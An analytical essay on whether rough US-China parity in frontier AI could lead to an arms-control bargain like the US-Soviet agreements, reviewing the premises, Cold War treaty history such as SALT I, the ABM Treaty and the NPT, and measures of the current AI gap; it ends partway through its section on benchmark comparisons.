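# Could AI parity lead to a US-China bargain, as nuclear parity did with the Soviet Union?

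## The argument that AI parity could produce a US-China bargain

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other as its main rival in the field. Since 2023, former officials, historians and policy analysts have urged the two countries to negotiate over the technology's dangers, and many cite the Cold War as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades, yet they agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and to cap, and later reduce, their missile launchers. Some proponents argue that Moscow bargained seriously over its arsenal only after it had caught up with Washington, and that China and the United States may do the same once China has caught up in AI.

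Spelled out as premises, the argument runs:

1. China and the United States are, or soon will be, roughly equal in frontier AI.
2. AI leaves each country exposed to harm that it cannot prevent alone.
3. Equality and exposure are what made the US-Soviet agreements possible.
4. Both countries would therefore gain from a deal.
5. Negotiators could define such a deal, each side could check that the other was keeping it, and each could offer enough to make signing worthwhile.

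Parity, meaning rough equality in some stated capability, is easy to confuse with exposure to a technology's dangers. Two unequal states can both fear an engineered pandemic and agree to guard against it. Parity alone gives states no obvious reason to stop racing if they have nothing to fear from the technology. A US-China agreement could therefore still happen if China turned out to be well behind, but it couldn't be attributed to parity.

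Supporters and critics tend to argue over the later premises. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, defend the claim that both states would gain, arguing that restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, objects that the US could check what the Soviet Union did but has no way to check Chinese promises about AI, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, rejects the nuclear comparison on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapon that inspectors could count and cap.

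### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) instead uses the term for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. The frontier moves, so a country that matches last year's best model has not reached parity today.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and it requires large numbers of specialised chips. A country can be close to its rival in model performance but far behind in computing power, and its position in military use may be different from both, so a claim of parity means little unless it specifies which kind. An estimate in the Hindustan Times article *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (September 2026) put China's total computing power at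 one-seventh of America's.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can recall the parameters once they are published. Most American frontier models are closed, while China is pushing for wide adoption of its open ones, as the Associated Press reported. This matters for any deal because the two governments can keep a capability to themselves only if their companies have not already released it in an open model.

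US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes successive rounds of controls that added technologies to the list, changed the performance thresholds for controlled chips and brought in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes. The controls partly explain China's shortage of computing power, and Washington could offer to relax them.

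### Hotlines, limits and grand bargains

People who call for a "deal" on AI can mean quite different things. The most modest deal is a confidence-building measure, which reduces misunderstanding without limiting either side's capabilities. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes such measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington announced after the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 are also confidence-building measures. They don't restrict either country's AI development, and they include no enforcement or verification.

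Arms control goes further by setting agreed limits on the numbers, types, testing or use of weapons between states that remain rivals. In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, which restricted the growth of US and Soviet missile forces. A similar agreement on AI might cap training compute or ban some military uses, and each government would want a way to detect cheating by the other.

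A grand bargain is a single settlement that trades concessions across several disputes, such as limits on AI in return for concessions on chips or tariffs, or assurances about Taiwan. Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar of relations with the United States, has proposed one. The Cold War is a poor guide to such a bargain because it has no clear US-Soviet example. The nearest is probably the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including both superpowers, put postwar borders, trade and human rights into one document, but it limited no weapons. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, which favours cooperation with Beijing modelled on the nuclear precedent, lists the arms control agreements, the non-proliferation regime and the hotlines as separate achievements. That is closer to how the superpowers worked. The Cold War is therefore weaker evidence for an all-in-one settlement than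 for a hotline.

### Who has made the case

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated with Moscow as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, popularized the comparison with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) start from shared danger. They ask whether AI could let small groups make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers, or whether it could weaken nuclear deterrents, and they conclude that governments must act before anyone knows the answers. They draw on the Cold War to argue that adversaries racing each other can still find common interests, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, above all in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else.

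Kissinger and Allison claim that the United States and China form a duopoly, because only they have the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. This does not imply parity between the two. Kissinger and Allison call the United States the leading AI superpower and say that China lags in advanced semiconductors.

Their history also doesn't fully support the parity argument. They say that each superpower learned to limit itself once neither could attack without triggering its own destruction. But they also describe earlier restraints, adopted while both sides were still seeking superiority, such as an informal understanding not to interfere with each other's surveillance and the ban on atmospheric testing. If so, parity may have been necessary for some agreements, but not for all of them.

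The two are cautious about the content of a deal. They argue that proposals to pause or abolish AI repeat nuclear-era schemes that failed, because no great power has ever renounced a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They also concede that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make a deal harder: companies develop it, nobody can count it the way they count warheads, and it advances too fast for negotiations that last decades. So they asked for a private conversation between Presidents Biden and Xi, an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and, in the longer run, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes. The first two are confidence-building measures rather than the arms control named in the essay's title. Allison was still arguing from shared danger in June 2026, when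 he told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that both countries recognise that applications of AI may be bad for both (Cao, 2026, *‘Looming dangers’ under China-US ties*).

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that China has reason to bargain before it reaches parity. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, his working paper dated 2 June 2026, calls for a détente (a negotiated easing of rivalry, as in the 1970s) based on an AI arms control agreement. Ferguson accepts that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces, but he says China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to American action before it can catch up.

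Ferguson therefore compares the present to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In his comparison, the equivalent of the bomb is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found serious flaws in widely used software. He estimates that the United States would have it for at least six months before China had an equal. A frightened China might respond by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson argues that the United States has its own reasons to settle, because it has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024 and cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race. He proposes that the two governments use their duopoly to stop the spread of Mythos-level models, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb in the late 1960s.

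This explains why Beijing might negotiate, but it does less to explain why Beijing would sign an agreement. The years Ferguson picks include one serious attempt at control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all atomic weapons under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues (cited by Hatz), Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to react the same way to any agreement on pacing (deliberately slowing frontier development) that would leave it permanently in second place.

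The observation that China talks because it trails can lead to conclusions other than Ferguson's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said much the same in May 2026, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, but he took it as a reason to keep the US lead. NIPP takes it as a reason for suspicion, since a country that is behind benefits from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up.

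Robert Rubin, US treasury secretary under President Clinton, made the comparison at the Bund Summit, an annual conference in Shanghai, on 19 October 2026. Securities Times' *罗伯特·鲁宾与黄益平对话人工智能、中美竞争与全球经济再平衡* (2026) gives the fullest account. Rubin warned that open-source AI, together with systems that improve themselves, could quickly multiply risks such as cyberattacks. He said Washington and Moscow had shown that two governments can distrust each other deeply and still cooperate, provided both recognise that a technology is dangerous. His argument assumes that both countries are exposed to the danger, and that recognising danger was enough to produce cooperation in the Cold War. It does not rely on parity. He also proposed no terms, and acknowledged that no concrete mechanism exists yet, according to Eastmoney's *美国前财政部长鲁宾：中美应高度重视AI安全并加强合作* (2026).

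The director of a Fudan University institute on cyberspace governance answered him in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. He wrote that the analogy deserves serious consideration, but that Washington could use the language of "arms control" to write its existing lead into international rules. He suggested starting with incident reporting, tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions, emergency channels and human control over critical systems. Most of these are closer to confidence-building than to arms control. Participants at the Bund Summit itself were no more ambitious. Financial Express' *Sino-American stability?*, a participant's account, records a consensus that a "G2", in which the two powers would jointly set the world's economic and geopolitical course, was unlikely.

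*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, puts the American lead in frontier models at two to three months and urges the two presidents to reset the competition. That estimate refers to model performance and is compatible with a sevenfold gap in computing power. Although the piece starts from near-parity, its reasoning has little in common with nuclear deterrence. It argues that an all-out race makes no sense because AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, and that Washington is wrong to refight the Cold War.

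Other proposals don't depend on parity. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says the nuclear analogy has "some merit" because superpowers are responsible for managing powerful technologies. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop drafted with an AI model, would limit talks to risks that both countries are vulnerable to and that neither can fully protect itself against alone. It assumes that neither will give up policies meant to preserve its advantages. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the two governments extend their existing understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to AI-accelerated biological threats, even though the conditions for comprehensive governance are missing.

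### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Bargaining between rivals is only one of their subjects. Some cover the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control an unfamiliar technology. Others cover great-power strategy, international institutions and treaties, or domestic safety rules like those for nuclear power stations. The focus has shifted over time from the discovery of fission to the later treaties and inspection regimes, so writers who agree that the nuclear age is the right comparison may still disagree about which period of it resembles the present.

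Critics usually object that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the comparison to hold. AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands, and governments do not agree on its risks as they did on nuclear risks after Hiroshima. Hatz's central finding is that much of the literature comparing the two does not depend on a close likeness. Writers borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability to describe today's rivalry precisely, including where it differs from the Cold War. They also look for warnings in nuclear history, most often in the Baruch Plan, and use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously.

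That is a good defence of the analogy, but it does not cover the parity argument, which predicts that the conditions that produced agreements in the Cold War will produce them again. That prediction does need the cases to be alike in the respects that mattered. It also rests on a single history, as some of the reviewed authors admit. The review covers only English-language work, so it provides little evidence about how scholars writing in Chinese use the comparison. It also selected works that set out to draw nuclear lessons, which are not the most likely to conclude that there are none.

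Two of the works Hatz covers address parity directly, and they separate the two conditions in premise 3. Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races in 2022 and found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched, so parity might make an AI race worse before it made anyone willing to negotiate. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what stability between them would mean.

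## What made US-Soviet arms control possible

The United States and the Soviet Union became vulnerable to each other several years before they became roughly equal in missiles. They signed some agreements in the years between and others afterwards, so we can check whether vulnerability or equality did more to bring them about.

### Why theorists wanted both sides to be able to retaliate

A state deters a nuclear attack through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing one. Bombers parked on a few airfields can destroy an enemy's cities, but they are useless for retaliation if the enemy can destroy them on the ground. At the end of the 1950s, the analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the nuclear balance was precarious and that deterrence would take sustained effort and hard choices. Many people in that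 decade had assumed that two states with nuclear weapons would deter each other automatically.

Suppose both sides have only exposed weapons. Each can disarm the other by striking first, and each knows that it may lose its own weapons if it waits and that the other is making the same calculation. In a crisis, either might attack out of fear, even if neither wanted a war. Now suppose both sides move their missiles into hardened underground silos and submarines. A surprise attack no longer disarms the victim, so the attacker can expect destruction in return, and neither side has to launch in a hurry. If neither can shield its cities from that retaliation, the two sides are in a state of mutual vulnerability, in which each can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it.

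In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that arms control should make both sides' retaliatory forces more secure, less prone to accidents and less dependent on striking quickly. An enemy who is confident of being able to retaliate has less reason to shoot first. By this logic, a weapon that can kill civilians but cannot hit the other side's missiles is safer than an accurate one, because it gives neither side a reason to strike first. Schelling compared this arrangement to an exchange of hostages. He acknowledged that it looked odd to people who thought of arms control as disarmament, since it might not involve getting rid of any weapons.

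By the same logic, missile defence can seem threatening. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one of them builds 300 interceptors. The interceptors would make little difference against a full attack. But if the side that built them strikes first and destroys 700 of its rival's missiles, they might stop most of the remaining 300. The rival therefore has reason to see the interceptors as preparation for an attack, and to build more missiles in response.

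American policy never followed this theory consistently, and neither did Schelling. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, President Kennedy read a Schelling memo about using nuclear weapons to frighten Moscow into backing down. It advised planning for "a war of nerve" in which the message mattered more than the target. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, and that eventually somebody would decide to use everything in a first strike.

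Gavin traces the contradiction to American commitments abroad. If nuclear war would destroy both countries, a threat to start one to defend West Berlin is hard to believe, so a government with distant allies keeps looking for ways to make its threats credible again. He still considers the idea that mutual vulnerability creates stability enormously important, and says it arguably provided the intellectual basis for the 1972 agreements.

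### What the 1972 agreements froze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against such missiles indefinitely.

The freeze covered launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The numbers below come from the treaty text in *Interim Agreement* (1972) and the negotiating history in *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, both published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

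| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimated) |
| SLBM launchers at signature | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers allowed if older launchers are dismantled | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet Union was therefore allowed about 2,360 launchers and the United States 1,710, a Soviet advantage of nearly 40 percent. On these numbers alone, Nixon appeared to have accepted inferiority, and some of his critics said he had.

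He could sign the agreement because of what it left out. It limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, but not how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. MIRVs gave the United States a lead in warheads, and it also had more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. The Soviet Union had heavier missiles that could carry a larger payload. The agreement also left out mobile land-based missiles, which neither side had yet, after Washington failed to get them banned.

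Geography made comparison harder still. Moscow wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, which would have included American aircraft based in Europe or on carriers but excluded Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. Washington insisted on counting only intercontinental systems, because the aircraft were there to protect its allies. Moscow also claimed the right to build more submarines if Britain or France did, and repeated the claim on the day of the signing. The American delegation rejected it both times. The two governments never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile, even though the agreement banned converting light-missile launchers into heavy-missile launchers.

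In 1972, parity meant that each side's advantages offset the other's. The Soviet Union led in launchers and payload, and the United States led in warheads, bombers and bases near its rival. The two governments had no agreed formula for weighing one kind of advantage against another. They could sign because both were secure enough to tolerate the differences and because the freeze was temporary. The US Senate disliked the arrangement enough to demand roughly equal limits in any future treaty.

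The Interim Agreement capped missile launchers, which satellites could count most easily, but did not limit MIRVs, the technology that most worried theorists like Schelling. MIRVs could make striking first much more attractive without changing the number of launchers. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker can fire everything and still leave 500 enemy missiles intact. With three warheads per missile, it can target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Submarines at sea would still survive and retaliate, so neither superpower lost its second-strike capability.

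### How the ABM Treaty kept both sides exposed

The ABM Treaty fit the theory better. In its first article, quoted by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each side promised not to build a missile defence for its national territory. It allowed two local exceptions, one around the capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each site could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a wider shield.

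Each country could therefore have at most 200 interceptors against an opponent with well over 1,500 missiles. The agreed interpretations reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) also closed a loophole by prohibiting interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead.

The exception for silos fits Schelling's reasoning. Interceptors around a missile field protect a country's ability to retaliate but not its population, so the other side gains less from striking first and can still deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The United States put its site at Grand Forks, a missile base in North Dakota. The Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow. The two governments later reduced the allowance to one site each.

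Each government also needed some confidence that the other was complying. The agreements relied on what diplomats called "national technical means", chiefly reconnaissance satellites, and gave neither side access to the other's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking and not to deliberately hide what it was doing. A Standing Consultative Commission handled questions about compliance.

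### The agreements that came before parity

If parity was what made agreement possible, the superpowers should have had little to sign before the late 1960s. Three agreements don't fit this.

The hotline came first, in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to get through, so the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Neither side had to give up any weapons, and the agreement did not depend on nuclear parity.

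In August 1963, the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union at the time. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table of estimates reproduced by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, gives 29,459 American warheads and 4,238 Soviet ones for that year, a ratio of about seven to one. *Historical Statistics of the United States* gives a slightly lower American figure of 29,049.

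The parity of 1972 was in long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union was still well behind in total warheads when it signed. The same reference work puts the American total at 26,919, while outside analysts usually estimate the Soviet total at around 14,000 to 15,000. These totals are a poor measure of each side's ability to destroy the other, because they include thousands of short-range weapons that could not have reached the other superpower.

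James Cameron, a historian of American nuclear policy, writes in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that by the time of the 1963 test ban, Kennedy had realised that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. In Cameron's account, Kennedy kept speaking of superiority to reassure West Germany and domestic critics even as he lost faith in its military use. Kennedy thus saw the two countries as mutually vulnerable years before parity, when the United States still had seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

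The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the superpowers signed in July 1968, is a less clear-cut case. By then the Soviet Union was building ICBMs quickly and had nearly caught up with the United States in land-based missiles. But Cameron dates the crucial compromises to the second half of 1966, when the United States still had a substantial lead. Washington quietly let a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet lapse, and Moscow stopped insisting on language that would have banned NATO's existing arrangements for training allied crews to deliver American weapons.

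None of these agreements restrained the superpowers much. Both could keep testing underground, and under the NPT other countries agreed to forgo the bomb while the nuclear powers committed only to pursue disarmament talks. No agreement before parity capped either side's main nuclear forces, so this evidence is consistent with a narrower version of the parity argument that applies only to such caps.

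Some of the diplomatic record supports that version. The United States first proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles in January 1964, when it would have preserved the American lead, but the proposal led to no agreement. FAS dates the first evidence of a Soviet reassessment to 1968. The two governments announced talks that July, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August postponed them. By the time negotiations started in November 1969, the Soviet Union had around 1,000 ICBMs, close to the American 1,054. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Cameron cites, argues that Moscow had become interested because it wanted to turn its growing power into diplomatic influence and prestige.

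Nixon, by contrast, wanted a ceiling on missiles before Soviet numbers rose further. The United States had not increased its number of missile launchers since 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding some 200 ICBMs a year. Nixon wrote to Kissinger that the Soviets had closed the gap and that Washington had to keep them from pulling ahead. He would have had less reason to seek a ceiling if the two arsenals had been equal and stable. On this evidence, Moscow would not bargain until it had caught up, and Washington would not until it feared being overtaken.

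### Rival explanations

Cameron himself explains arms control politically, as one tool the superpowers used to contain threats to an international order they both dominated and wanted to keep. He argues that a search for strategic stability cannot explain how the talks began or developed, because the superpowers kept improving their weapons in ways that undermined stability.

Germany was the most urgent of those threats in 1963. Moscow feared that a nuclear-armed West Germany might try to undo the country's postwar division. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, reads Soviet pressure on West Berlin as a signal of that fear. The test ban made it much harder for any new country to develop a bomb. It also came with an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone.

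China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, raised a broader fear that if a country the CIA considered close to bare subsistence could build the bomb, many others might follow. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, listed India, Japan, Israel and Sweden among the possibilities. Both superpowers stood to lose influence over smaller states, and either might be drawn into a regional nuclear war. Their cooperation on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks much like two leading firms agreeing to keep competitors out of the market. Several regional powers, including India and Israel, refused to sign, and even some allies suspected a joint US-Soviet scheme to run the world.

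This explanation fits the agreements of the 1960s better than parity does, though it probably explains American decisions better than Soviet ones. Cameron draws most of his evidence from American officials and Western historians. He shows that Soviet leaders shared some of these fears, but he can say less about how much the fears influenced their decisions.

Fear of war also played a part. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev concluded that confrontation had run its course, and this change in the Soviet position allowed Kennedy to pursue the test ban. The crisis explains the hotline well, since the hotline followed within eight months and addressed a problem the crisis had exposed. It explains the missile limits less well, because nearly ten years passed between the crisis and the Moscow summit, and the Soviet Union spent much of that time building missiles as fast as it could.

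Satellites influenced the form of the 1972 agreements more than the decision to negotiate. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, long before either side agreed to limit its missiles. But they made it possible to count silos and submarines without inspectors, and the negotiators limited those. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. Washington wanted to ban mobile missiles because they would be hard to monitor. Without satellites, each government would have had to accept foreign inspectors or take the other's word, and the Interim Agreement would probably have been impossible.

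Cost mattered most in missile defence, where the American programme was expensive and many doubted that it would work. In August 1969 the Senate preserved its funding by a single vote. Nixon had wanted the system as a bargaining chip, and he saw from the vote how hard it would be to fund new weapons if the talks failed. The vote was close in large part because opposition to the Vietnam War had become opposition to military spending in general. Nixon also needed something to show for his promise of peace.

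By late 1970 Nixon had made no progress on Vietnam or on his approach to China, and the arms talks had stalled. Moscow wanted to limit only missile defences, where the United States had better technology, while Washington insisted on including offensive missiles. The White House accelerated the talks because it needed a breakthrough somewhere. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to pair a permanent treaty on defences with some temporary limits on offensive missiles. Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the deal, but Cameron considers it the best available given Congress's hostility to new programmes.

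Domestic politics explains fairly well why the United States agreed when it did. It also suggests that the agreement depended on Nixon's political weakness at home. If Congress had been willing to pay for more missiles and a full defensive system, he might have held out for better terms, whatever the balance of forces.

Some historians go further and treat the talks as a form of competition. John Maurer, as Cameron reports, argues that Nixon combined arms control with new weapons to cap the Soviet build-up and channel the race into technology, where the United States was stronger. American plans support his argument. While defending the agreements in public, the administration expected to have around 3,200 MIRV warheads when the freeze expired, and went ahead with the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. McNamara had used similar reasoning in 1963, when he told the Senate that the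 test ban could increase the American lead because the United States was better at testing underground.

The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green add that some American officials hoped the new weapons would limit damage to the United States in a nuclear war, which means these officials had not accepted mutual vulnerability as permanent. Others valued the weapons mainly for the impression they made on allies and on Moscow. Nixon told his National Security Council that "appearances matter" to allies and the public.

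Moscow bargained in the same spirit, since its preferred treaty would have limited American defences but not Soviet missiles. The agreements still involved real concessions, because each government gave up something it might have built. Each also believed that it had steered the competition away from its rival's strength. A deal on those terms requires the two sides to have different strengths, which is another reason why arms control did not depend on exact equality.

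### Linkage and the decline of détente

The arms agreements were part of the wider policy of détente. In pursuing it, Kissinger tried to use linkage, which makes progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. The Soviet Union wanted American technology and trade, and Kissinger hoped to exchange these for Soviet help in getting the United States out of Vietnam.

Nixon and Kissinger first planned to use the prospect of nuclear talks to get Moscow to pressure North Vietnam. This produced little, and by 1971 the administration was pursuing an arms agreement because everything else had stalled. The most important bargain of détente therefore came after Nixon and Kissinger had stopped waiting for Soviet concessions on other issues. The unwritten understanding over Berlin in 1963 had worked better, perhaps because both parts of it dealt with the same problem, German power.

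Linkage was also hard to control once Congress took it up. Senator Henry Jackson and his allies held up a trade deal to make Moscow let more Jews emigrate. A Hoover Institution essay on Kissinger notes that emigration had been rising while he handled the matter quietly and fell after the public pressure began. By December 1975, Kissinger was complaining that domestic disputes had taken away both the rewards he could offer Moscow and his means of resisting it in Angola, where Cuban troops and Soviet weapons were helping one side in a civil war.

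The two governments had never agreed on what détente covered. In 1975, Soviet leaders said publicly that it did not rule out support for national liberation struggles. Many Americans saw Angola and the fall of Saigon as proof that Moscow was exploiting détente. Ronald Reagan called it a one-way street while governor of California and promised to scrap it when he campaigned against President Ford in 1976. Satellites had not settled every argument about arms control compliance either. In September 1975, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated an estimate that accused the Soviet Union of cheating on its SALT commitments.

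The essay agrees with Kissinger that détente worked, because it reduced the risk of war and gave the United States time to recover from Vietnam and economic trouble. It also cites interviews conducted after the Cold War with senior Soviet officers, who recalled that by the early 1970s the military leadership had stopped believing it could win a nuclear war. If those recollections are accurate, acceptance of vulnerability outlasted détente. That acceptance never stopped the two sides from competing everywhere else.

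At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed that the next arms treaty would set equal limits, as the Senate had demanded. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, kept those numbers. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Its limits therefore never took legal effect, although the unequal limits of 1972 had done so within five months. Both governments said they would observe the SALT II limits anyway, but Washington abandoned its commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty*.

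### New START and the conditions for agreement

The last of these agreements was New START, which the United States and Russia negotiated in 2010 and extended in 2021. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries informally keep to its main limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump said he wanted a better treaty. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

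FAS's *The Aftermath* describes the end of New START as leaving strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. That slightly overstates how continuous the earlier limits were, because the Interim Agreement was due to last only five years and SALT II never entered into force. For much of the period after 1977, restraint depended on political promises of the kind that Moscow offered again in 2026. Nothing has replaced New START, and a paper published later that year by Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still listed no successor.

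American officials said they wanted something different mainly because New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, and did not include China, which refuses to join such talks. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", as RFE/RL (2026) reported. Perry World House also blames the war in Ukraine and doubts that anyone can adapt the superpower model to three nuclear peers.

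When the treaty lapsed, the United States and Russia still had roughly equal numbers of deployed strategic warheads. Each could still destroy the other, and each still had satellites. Parity and mutual vulnerability are therefore not enough to produce an agreement, even between governments with half a century of experience negotiating arms control.

Of the conditions that made arms control possible, mutual vulnerability is the most likely to have been necessary, at least for limits on the superpowers' own forces. It existed, or American leaders believed it did, before any of the agreements of 1963 to 1972, and the ABM Treaty makes no sense without it. The NPT is a partial exception, since both governments would have had reason to keep the bomb from spreading even if one of them had been safe from the other. Every agreement also needed a specific danger or cost that both governments wanted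 to avoid.

The hotline, the test ban and the NPT did not require parity. The missile ceilings may have, because Moscow would not discuss them seriously until it had nearly caught up, but that inference rests on a single rivalry. Other states have accepted unequal ceilings. Japan agreed to a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States in 1922, although it came to resent the ratio and withdrew from the naval treaties in the 1930s. The Soviet case suggests that a proud rival is unlikely to sign a ceiling that fixes it in second place.

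The ceilings also required something each side could count from outside the other's territory. The shock of the Cuban missile crisis, the expense of missile defence and the backlash over Vietnam helped but were not necessary. They mainly affected when the two governments reached agreement and on what terms.

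## How close China and the United States are in frontier AI

Satellites let Washington and Moscow see roughly when their missile forces drew level, but nothing in AI is as easy to count as missiles. During 2026, analysts' estimates of China's lag ranged from two to nine months, and their estimates of the gap in scores ranged from about 3 percent to nearly 30 percent, as they were mostly measuring different things.

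### Scores on public rankings

The best-known figure for the gap between the top American and Chinese models is 2.7 percent, from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The figure is based on data from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those in chess. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

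The percentage is not very meaningful, because the zero point on such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would still be 39 points but only 1.6 percent. The expected share of votes is a more useful measure. Under the standard chess formula, a model with a 39-point lead would win about 56 percent of votes. According to Fortune (2026), the American lead in May 2023 was more than 300 points, which would have won about 85 percent. So Chinese models have caught up in producing answers that people like, but these votes are a weak test of whether a model can break into a network or carry out a long research project.

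Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also estimated that the gap shrank from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The estimate fell to around 3 percent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

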